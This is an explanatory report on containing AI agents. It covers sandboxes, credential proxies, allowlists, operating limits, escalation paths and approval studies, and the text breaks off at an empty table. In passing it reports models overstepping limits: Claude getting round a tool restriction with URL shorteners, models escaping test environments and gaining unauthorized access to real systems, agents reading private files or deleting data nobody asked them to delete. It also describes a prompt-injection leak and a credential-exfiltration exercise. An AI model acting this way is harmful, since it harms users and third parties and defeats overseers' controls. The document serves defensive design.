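File limits and network limits depend on each other. A program with free network access can send out every file it can read, and a program that can write anywhere may be able to change the settings that restrict its network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, therefore treats both limits as necessary.

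### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The chat service claude.ai can run code for users, Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer, and Cowork is for people who may never have written a program.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer, in an operating-system sandbox | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
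| What the code can reach | The files in that session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved network addresses | The folder the user chose, Claude's settings folder, approved network addresses |
| What the user must understand | Nothing about commands | Shell commands, to judge requests for permission | Which folder to share, but nothing about commands |
| What the isolation costs | Container start-up and no lasting workspace | Very little delay, but some tools don't work | Starting a full virtual machine |

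The claude.ai container lasts for one session, so anything a bad run leaves in it disappears. It uses gVisor, container software that puts an extra layer between a program and the server's kernel. Because the code never runs on the user's computer, Anthropic focused most of its security work before launch on protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. However, Claude can't work directly in the user's folders.

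Claude Code needs access to the programmer's files and tools to be useful. At launch, it could read files freely but asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users soon stopped paying close attention to these requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets commands run largely without interruption, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

The 84% figure measures interruptions rather than safety. The sandbox limits what an unapproved command can do, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions occurred before and after sandboxing. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the effect on speed as minimal, though some tools, including the container software Docker, don't work inside the sandbox.

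According to Anthropic's current documentation, users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, and in one permission mode this needs no approval. A company can prevent both in its settings.

Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic calls it "not a complete isolation boundary" and recommends isolating all of Claude Code when it runs unattended.

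An office worker may not know whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork that did not depend on the user's judgement. In the first version, the whole agent, including its harness, ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it.

The first version of Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness onto the real computer, but Claude still runs code inside the virtual machine. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and addresses that code can reach.

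Anthropic also moved out the locally installed tool servers, programs that connect Claude to databases and other software. They now run like any other program on the computer, so an administrator has to decide which ones to trust.

SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found a way past Cowork's inner sandbox and network restrictions on Windows. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because an attacker would already have to be able to run code on the user's computer. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the computer from the agent, since such an attacker could probably read many of the user's files without Cowork.

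### Keeping credentials away from generated code

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs long tasks for other companies. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first design put the harness, the code Claude wrote and the access tokens in the same container. An attacker who could plant instructions for Claude only had to get it to read the tokens in its container, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

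Anthropic judged that giving the agent a narrower token was not enough, because narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and models keep improving. A newer model had already made one workaround in Anthropic's harness unnecessary.

The shop could make the same mistake with a seemingly harmless token that can only add notes to orders, because warehouse staff may treat a note that says "send replacement" as an instruction. The person who chose the token's scope would have to know that and assume that the model could not discover it.

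A narrow limit also failed in one case from Anthropic's October disclosure, where Claude used URL shorteners to get past the restrictions on its web-page tool.

In the new design of Managed Agents, generated code runs where it cannot reach the tokens. If the shop used the service, a request for order 4417 would go through these steps:

1. Claude writes a tool call to look up the order.
2. The call goes to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
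3. The proxy fetches the shop's real credential from a vault, a protected store outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy calls the order system and passes back the result.

The harness never receives the credential either. The separation also cut the median wait for the model's first output by roughly 60%, because a session no longer waits for a container that it may not need.

Scoping is still necessary when credentials are kept separate from the code, because code that can't read a credential may still be able to use it through the proxy. If the credential in the vault can refund any amount, a request for $6,400 goes through just as it would have without the vault. The shop needs the vault to prevent theft of the credential, and it needs a narrow scope or a policy check to prevent misuse.

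The online version of Claude Code uses both. Anthropic gives the sandbox a limited credential that works only with a proxy for git, the software that tracks changes to code. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that Claude is uploading changes only to the branch (the working version of the code) chosen for that session. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request.

Anthropic's documentation describes a similar safeguard for a user's own machine, a setting that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a password or key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value when a request leaves for an approved address. The user has to list each credential because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect.

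Protecting credentials does not protect other data. Pluto Security, a firm that examined Managed Agents, considers the vault the system's strongest security property but found that the default settings leave network access unrestricted. With those defaults, an attacker might not get the shop's database password but could still get the customer records the agent had read.

### Settings that took effect too early

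Some of the boundaries in these products failed. When a programmer opens a folder of someone else's code, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user had agreed. The flawed versions read settings from the folder before asking, and in the simplest case those settings could start a program.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or acts on a project's settings. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) describes a related flaw, disclosed in September, that affected Claude Code and six other coding agents, so this kind of mistake is not limited to one company.

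An agent could also loosen its own limits by changing its settings. If a sandboxed command could edit the file that holds the sandbox's rules, later commands could run with weaker ones. Anthropic therefore stops sandboxed commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, even those inside the project folder. A user can lift this block only by turning off the sandbox's file limits altogether.

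### A harmful request from the agent's own user

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

By comparison, single prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan. The two tests differ in many ways, but a large gap is expected because injection defences look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, and in the other test the request came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

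Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. These limits could prevent the agent from accessing the credential file, or block the transfer whatever the reason for it.

Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code's default settings provide only part of this protection. Commands can read credential files unless the user has blocked access to them, according to Anthropic's documentation. When a command needs a new network address, Claude Code normally asks the user, and an employee who had already trusted the prompt might well approve it. A company that wants protection against this kind of trick should choose the stricter setting, which refuses unlisted addresses without asking.

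### What an approved address allows

In Cowork, Claude leaked a user's files by uploading them to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service. The proxy allowed the request because the destination address was on its allowlist, but it did not check whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

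Anthropic now treats each address on an allowlist as permission to use every function available there. If the shop lets its sandbox contact an email provider to read delivery reports, code in the sandbox may also be able to email the customer list to a stranger. The provider can add functions later, so the permission can grow without anyone at the shop editing the list. A safer proxy would allow only requests for delivery reports.

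Claude Code's own proxy can't make that distinction by default, because it does not look inside encrypted connections. It also relies on the address a program gives it, and Anthropic warns that code could use this to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

An approved service can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. SecurityBrief US reports that the environment allowed network access only for installing software packages through an internal proxy. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that proxy and eventually reached a machine with internet access.

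### A boundary that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

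A simple test without a language model would probably have revealed the problem. A small program inside the sandbox tries to contact an outside address and read a forbidden file, and the test passes if both attempts fail.

Anthropic now wants its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to keep access keys outside the environment. It also wants them to have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, before the test begins. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations that ran on its own sandbox software, it found no escapes, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

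Anthropic also recommends telling models "You should not access the internet" rather than telling them they have no access. A model whose prompt wrongly describes the environment as sealed may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise, as some of these models did.

Fail-safe defaults can make such mistakes less dangerous. Anthropic also offers Claude Code's sandbox as a separate program that can restrict any other program. Without a settings file, it blocks the network and allows writing in only a few folders. The sandbox built into Claude Code is less strict by default, because if it can't start, commands still run without it.

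### Standard and custom parts

Anthropic reports that the standard parts of its designs held, namely the hypervisors, gVisor, and the filters that restrict a program's requests to the kernel. The flaws were in software Anthropic built around them, such as the allowlist proxy. The standard parts have been exposed to attackers for years, so their developers have already found and fixed many weaknesses.

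Custom code can have subtle bugs. For example, a shortcut inside a shared folder may point to a file elsewhere on the computer. Cowork has to find where the shortcut leads before checking whether that location is allowed. If it checked first, it would approve the shortcut and then open a file outside the shared folder.

"Use standard parts" is only a rough rule. The package proxy in OpenAI's test environment came from an outside vendor but still failed. Sandbox products can also be hard for buyers to judge because, as Willison complains, they rarely come with thorough documentation.

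A builder has to write some custom code, because only the shop knows which requests to its order system are safe. It makes sense to keep that code short and spend most of the reviewing time on it.

### What security staff can no longer see

Many companies install software that monitors staff computers for signs of an attack. This software can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which it detects only as a single process. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed. Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

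A company that has to monitor every computer might therefore have to reject Cowork, even though its virtual machine protects the rest of the computer better than a process sandbox like Claude Code's does. Monitoring software can usually observe commands in Claude Code's sandbox because they run as ordinary processes.

Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. If hidden text in a document leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay. The inspector can be a small model, which will miss some attacks.

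## Operating limits and escalation to people

Even in a sandbox with a policy check on each action, an agent can do harm by running too long, for example by spending too much or deleting thousands of files it has permission to delete. Operating limits cap the agent's steps, running time, spending and retries, and how much it can destroy.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents into 23 categories. The largest, with 1,017 reports, covers agents that kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

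The shop might set these limits:

| Limit | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 35 per customer request | Stop and pass the request to staff |
| Time | Five minutes per request | Stop and keep any finished work |
| Retries | Four identical tool calls | Refuse the call and let the agent try something else |
| Spending | $500 in refunds a day | Hold further refunds and alert a manager |
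| Destructive actions | 100 deleted files per task | Block deletion, restore the files and ask |

Code outside the model has to do the counting, because a step limit written only in the prompt is a stated limit.

A step limit caps the length of a run but doesn't restrict what the agent does during it. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its high-effort runs in AuthorizationBench, usually without finishing the task. In one of these runs, the user asked for the current quarter's target figure. The agent searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file there before it ran out of steps.

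### A cap on deletions

In one accident, an agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A cap of 100 deletions would have stopped it after about 0.2 seconds, before a person could react. Someone who pressed a stop button after ten seconds would have lost about 4,660 files.

The cap works only if it counts deleted files. A single shell command can delete a whole folder, so a harness that counted tool calls might record one deletion when 48,000 files were lost. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions that counts effects instead. An email to two recipients uses two units of the allowance, even if both addresses are the same. The user and the application each set an allowance, so if the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the system rejects the second.

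The period a limit covers also matters. With a limit of 100 deletions a minute instead of 100 per task, the agent would need eight hours to delete 48,000 files. That gives people time to notice, but if the agent runs overnight and nobody checks, it will still delete them all. A limit of 100 per task stops the agent after 100 deletions even if nobody is watching.

A cap of 100 files also obstructs a user who does want to delete 5,000 old log files. The system could ask the user once to approve the whole batch, showing the folder and the number of files. Fifty requests for 100 files each would give no more protection, and the user would probably read them less carefully.

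### Stopping and undoing

Stopping is usually enough when unfinished work does no harm, as with a half-written report. Undoing an agent's actions takes preparation. For example, an agent that reaches the deletion cap has already removed 100 files, and the company can restore them easily only if it has a backup or the delete tool first moves files to a holding folder.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a harness that can undo individual commands. If the approval step blocks a command, the harness rolls back the command's changes and returns the reason to the agent. The paper also tests YoloFS, which blocks nothing. YoloFS gives the agent a summary of the changes after every command, along with commands for inspecting and reverting them.

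Neither design can recall a sent email or a refund that has reached the customer's bank, so limits on those actions have to apply before the agent acts.

### Repetition and completion in small models

In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) measured how much limits on repetition help models small enough to run on a home computer. They tested five harnesses with four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Each of the 18 tasks required an agent to produce certain files, which a program scored from 0 to 1. Their own harness, Mingbird, had the highest average score of the five at every model size.

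Mingbird is built around completion checks. When the model reports that it has finished, code runs six checks, such as whether the required files exist, before accepting the claim. Turning off all six lowered the average score by 0.080 for the smallest model and 0.117 for the next smallest, and made almost no difference for the other two. All of these differences could be due to chance.

A rule against repetition seems to matter more. It blocks a tool after eight calls in a row, or an identical call after four. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model produced at least one required file with the rule and none without it, and no task showed the reverse. Each version ran only once per task, and repeating a run with this model changes a task's score by 0.37 on average, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The difference in which tasks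 produced files is better evidence that the rule helps.

The transcripts show how repeating a command can make a run fail. In a harness called pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder with a command that failed. It issued a listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical, and each error message lengthened the input until there was no room left. On the same task, Mingbird blocked the repeated call and cleared most of the input, and the model then finished. A retry limit can therefore help a model complete its task, as well as stop a run.

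Wang and Huang tested this rule only on their smallest model, and larger models may need it less. In the Reddit data, complaints about agents that keep running without making progress were most common in communities whose members run models on their own computers.

Completion checks are still useful for finding out what happened. Of 357 runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally. An operator who counted every normal exit as a success would have miscounted those 85. For a refund, a similar check could query the payment provider about whether the money had moved.

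The study also shows why a harness should keep partial work when time runs out. The researchers set most time limits at 1.3 times the longest completed earlier run. Even so, 58 runs reached the limit with some required files already written. When the researchers scored those files instead of giving the runs zero, pi's average with the 3.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.714 to 0.869.

### Designing an escalation path

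If a limit leads to a person, the builder has to decide in advance what triggers the request, who receives it, what they see and what happens if they don't answer. The shop could specify two of its escalations like this:

| | Large refund | Mass deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A refund above $50 | The 100th deletion in a task |
| Recipient | The person handling refunds, then a manager after four hours | The owner of the folder |
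| Information shown | Amount, price paid, delivery date, earlier refunds, the customer's photograph | Folder, number of files, a sample of names, the user's original request |
| If nobody answers | No payment, and the claim stays open with its original date | Deletion stays blocked and the files are restored |

The information should come from the shop's records and the exact tool call, because if the model had misread a date, its summary would probably repeat the error.

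The default when an escalation fails depends on what the agent has already done. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes an agent that rebooks business flights. The agent can act alone on domestic trips in the same cabin if the extra fare is below a cap. It escalates international travel, visa risks, policy exceptions and larger fare differences. While it waits, it may hold a seat at the current fare, and if the escalation fails, it releases the hold. The traveller may then face a higher fare, but the company has not bought a ticket that nobody approved.

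### The discount workflow

Sahakyan builds an approval step into a program for a restaurant chain. A manager proposes a discount for a particular day, and a person has to approve it before it applies.

1. The program records the day and the percentage, in this case Saturday and 12%.
2. It looks up normal Saturday sales, $3,000, and calculates the cost of the discount as 0.12 × $3,000 = $360.
3. It asks for approval and waits. No later step can run in the meantime.
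4. It accepts "approve" or "reject", and treats any other answer as "reject".
5. It follows the branch for that answer and reports the result.

Treating an invalid answer as a rejection is a fail-safe default. Someone who types "yes" has to start again, but nobody can approve a discount through a typo.

The example's escalation path also has no named recipient or time limit, so the program waits indefinitely if nobody answers. Sahakyan wants the reviewer to see the cost before deciding, but the sample code shows only "Approve discount?" and prints the $360 afterwards.

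The estimate can be wrong because the program recognises "Sat" but not "Saturday", and it assumes sales of $1,500 for any day it doesn't recognise. A manager who typed "Saturday" would get an estimate of $180 instead of $360. Even the $360 leaves out any extra customers the discount attracts. Requiring approval prevents unapproved discounts, but a manager can still approve a bad one.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

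Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic concluded that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated, a decline known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate suggests fatigue but does not measure mistakes, since a careful reviewer will also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user approves 930. The 70 refusals could include all 20 harmful requests or none, so the user's error rate on harmful requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

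Users' other choices fit the fatigue explanation better. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not accept everything it shows them, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

To measure mistakes directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

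Fatigue could explain that decline, but the testers missed most of the commands even at the start. Many may not have read or understood them. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they might be more careful with their own work. These results should still worry a company that relies on approval as its last protection.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently. Anthropic reports that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach suits a coding task that slowly goes in the wrong direction, but it would not have helped against 466 deletions a second unless a rate limit had slowed the agent first.

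### Letting users write the rules

Letting people make decisions in advance can also reduce the number of requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a test of this approach in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

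Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In another, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. Participants in the last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
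|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. The difference between them and the people who approved every action is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between them and the people who used automated review is less certain. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

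The weak result came mostly from the "ask" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. All the private-information actions went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the task required. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and only 10 of 35 chose "never".

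Yan can't say why this group approved so often when asked. Selection may explain some of the difference, because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would then not be asked about it.

The automated-review results also cast doubt on human approval as a safeguard. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to every participant, but people still approved 46% of them, so asking them stopped only about half. The session took around 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so people might decide better or worse in daily life.

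Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, a system could propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. For reversible actions, it could also show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Both would leave the user fewer questions to answer, though a countdown protects only someone who is watching the screen.

### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with automated review. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

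Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an action passes through the system:

1. Code allows tools that can only read or search, along with any actions the user has specifically permitted. It suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. Code also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a model that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
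4. If that model blocks the action, the system runs it again on the same information, this time with reasoning, to catch false alarms.
5. If the answer is still to block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell without those results whether Claude found the job in a list or made it up.

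The full system missed about 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The first review alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the second review removes most false alarms but also lets more overeager actions through. With only 52 examples, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

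If 20 of 10,000 commands were overeager, auto mode would block about 17 of them and miss about 3. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 benign commands. These mistaken blocks are tolerable because each usually requires only one more attempt. If each block were instead a question for a person, about 40 of the 57 questions would be false alarms.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells Claude to "clean up the PR" is asking it to tidy a set of proposed code changes, but has not clearly permitted it to overwrite the project's history.

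After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user. If there is no one to ask, Claude Code ends the process. This is a complete escalation rule, with a trigger, a recipient and a default. The user also gets far fewer questions than if they had to approve every action, which may make each one easier to take seriously.

In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

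An outside test found much higher miss rates when users left the limits of a request unclear. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as deleting old files, without saying whose files they could delete. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%).

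For 132 of those 143 actions, neither the request nor any tool result contained the rule that the action broke, so the reviewers could hardly apply it. When the researchers added one statement of the scope, such as permission to delete only files owned by Alex, the share of these actions that the reviewers missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

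A stronger reviewer did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 harmful actions instead of 10, but only because the model refused to answer whenever it reached the second review. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. This default stopped harmful actions when the reviewer failed, but it also raised mistaken blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions.

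For the shop, stating the scope costs one sentence and seems well worth adding for any limit that its policy checks don't already enforce.

### Asking too little and asking too much

Mittal and colleagues found 276 reports of under-escalation, in which an agent took a consequential action without asking, and 81 of over-escalation, in which an agent asked when it should have carried on. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than an unnecessary question, so these counts do not show that under-escalation is three times as common. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the share who had encountered each type of failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

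Survey participants rated over-escalation at 1.9 out of 5 for severity, among the lowest of the 23 categories, but considered under-escalation both serious and hard to notice. This favours asking when in doubt, but the survey measured annoyance at individual questions. Asking too much does more harm later, when users approve requests without reading them or turn the requests off.

AuthorizationBench, by Zhang and colleagues, offers some evidence that agents overstep less often when they consult the user. Agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs in which they did not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

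The link between asking the user and overstepping less often is only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly on tasks where the limit was easier to recognise, and would have overstepped less often on those tasks anyway. Models that asked more often also did not always overstep much less. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, but their overall rates of overstepping were within two percentage points.

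The simulated user in those tests was also unusually reliable. It answered every question and was designed to refuse any proposal that went beyond the task. Real users may be away from their desks, and Yan's participants approved at least 40% of such proposals in every group.

A calculation can help a builder decide when the agent should ask a person to review an action. If a fraction *p* of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches a fraction *r* of those, and a wrong action costs *L*, then one review saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. The review is worth doing if that saving exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. This leaves out any good actions the reviewer refuses by mistake.

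Suppose 2% of the shop's proposed refunds are wrong, staff catch 60% of those, and each review costs $2 in staff time. Reviewing a refund then saves more than it costs, on average, if the refund is above about $167, since 0.02 × 0.6 × $167 is roughly $2. If staff caught only 13.6%, as the paid testers did, the threshold would rise to about $735. Staff may catch a smaller share of errors when they receive more requests, so a shop that asked them to review every refund above $10 might catch fewer of its large mistakes.

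## What production deployments show

Benchmarks can measure how a boundary changes an agent's work, but not whether companies build such boundaries. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. All 20 teams had an agent in production or in a pilot with real users, and so did 86 of the people surveyed. The paper's main results cover only these systems.

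### How companies limit their agents

In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five (60 responses). The shop's agent needed three model calls to refund the kettle, so ten steps are plenty for a simple request, but they would rarely be enough to add a feature to a large program.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of their agents' tasks in advance. One of these agents helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within these tasks but cannot change their order.

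Only one team let its agent explore without a planned sequence. The team ran the agent in a sandbox and checked the results automatically. This is close to the approach Anthropic recommends, but one case isn't enough to tell how well it works elsewhere.

The teams also described several limits on access. None of them covers everything:

| Control | Example from the interviews | What it leaves open |
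|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports for engineers | A wrong report can mislead the engineer |
| Wrapper interface | The agent calls simplified functions that hide the details of the live system | Any harm those functions allow |
| Sandbox with checks | Coded rules test the agent's changes before they reach the live system | Faults that the rules don't test for |
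| Permissions copied from the user | The agent can reach only what the employee using it can reach | Anything that employee could delete by mistake |

The last control keeps an employee from using the agent to read a colleague's salary. It protects much less against accidents, because most employees have permission to destroy their own work.

Some of the limits in the study are not strictly boundaries. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they restrict agents partly through prompts, which state limits without enforcing them. The ten-step figure could also reflect either a counter in code or a short workflow that ends when someone reads the result. The study is therefore better evidence that companies restrict their agents than that they enforce the restrictions in software.

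The teams behind these designs put correct results first and treated security largely as a by-product of choices such as read-only access. They said they limited steps because the problems were difficult, the model's plans were unpredictable and they needed quick answers. Yet 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. One team that handles medical records relied on a contract that forbids the model's provider to train on them. The contract gives the team a legal claim if the provider breaks it, but it does not stop the records from leaving the team's systems.

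### People as part of the design

Of the 31 people who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% rely on human reviewers, 52% use a model as a judge and 42% use coded rules. Many combine these methods, and every interviewed team that uses a model as a judge also has people review some of the model's decisions. The judge scores its confidence in each answer, and the system sends low-confidence answers to experts.

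The teams also send the experts a random sample of the high-confidence answers, which can reveal errors that the confidence threshold misses. If experts find 3 mistakes in a sample of 200, a team can estimate that about 1.5% of the unreviewed answers are wrong.

Human review is practical partly because most of these agents don't need to answer quickly. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams can run their agents in the background. An agent that prepares insurance paperwork overnight can wait for a clinician to review it in the morning. A voice agent has to respond during the telephone call, so its builder has to rely more on limits that work without a person.

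More than half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own employees. Teams said they started with internal users because mistakes were less serious there and experts were readily available. Agents that served customers usually assisted an expert who checked the output. The shop's support agent, which answers customers directly and moves money, would therefore be more ambitious than most of these deployments.

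### Why the survey can't show that limits caused success

Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached users, so they have no comparable data on abandoned ones. If 16 of 20 abandoned projects had also fixed the order of tasks in advance, fixed workflows would not explain why the deployed systems survived. The true figure could be higher or lower.

The sample may also favour certain kinds of company. The researchers began the interviews with teams in their professional network and advertised the survey at events, in an online course and on social media. They describe the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

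The models have changed since then too. Several teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all now more than a year old, and some teams may have since raised their step limits. The study still shows that most of these organisations put agents to work in 2025 without giving them open-ended control, even though they could have bought a general-purpose agent that had it.

### A fixed workflow at a finance company

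*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example. Zafin, a company that makes pricing software for banks, used its own agent platform on 49 feature requests. Thirty were for a large pricing engine and 19 for an application that bankers use to negotiate deals.

A request goes through these stages:

1. A product manager describes the result the customer needs.
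2. The request enters a workflow with a fixed order of steps. Depending on the risk, a person may have to approve it at this point.
3. The agent writes a plan, which a person can approve or send back.
4. The agent carries out each step in whatever way it chooses, but has to supply the evidence that the step demands, such as test results or screenshots.
5. If something is unclear, the agent submits a question, and the work waits until someone answers.
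6. A person reviews the result.

Each agent has its own identity in the company's staff directory, with only the permissions its role requires. A proxy limits which outside addresses the agent can contact. The system logs every action under the agent's identity, so an investigator can tell which agent made a change, which would be impossible if several agents shared one account.

People had to intervene an average of 2.9 times per request, for example to steer the agent or clarify something. The median was two, so a minority of requests needed much more attention than the rest. The average request took 7.8 cycles of work, so people intervened about once every 2.7 cycles. A company that adopts a similar design should expect its staff to remain involved, even though the workflow is fixed.

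Zafin's developers estimated that the platform saved 53% of the effort on average, with 38% for the pricing engine and 76% for the negotiation application. Their team leaders reviewed these estimates, but nobody built the same features without the platform for comparison. All six people who wrote the study work for Zafin, and they did not measure the quality or maintainability of the code.

Daya and colleagues conclude that productivity and control need not conflict. Their results are consistent with this, since developers estimated a saving on every request while the controls were on. But all 49 requests ran under the same controls, so the study can't show how much the controls slowed the work or how many errors they prevented. A count of the actions that the permissions or the proxy blocked would have helped to estimate the number of errors prevented.

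### Four accidents without an attacker

General-purpose agents that people run on their own computers often have much wider access than the systems in these two studies. In four accidents from 2026, such an agent deleted valuable data that nobody had asked it to delete, and no attacker was involved.

| | Family photos (February) | PocketOS (April) | 48,000 files (September) | Law notes (November) |
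|---|---|---|---|---|
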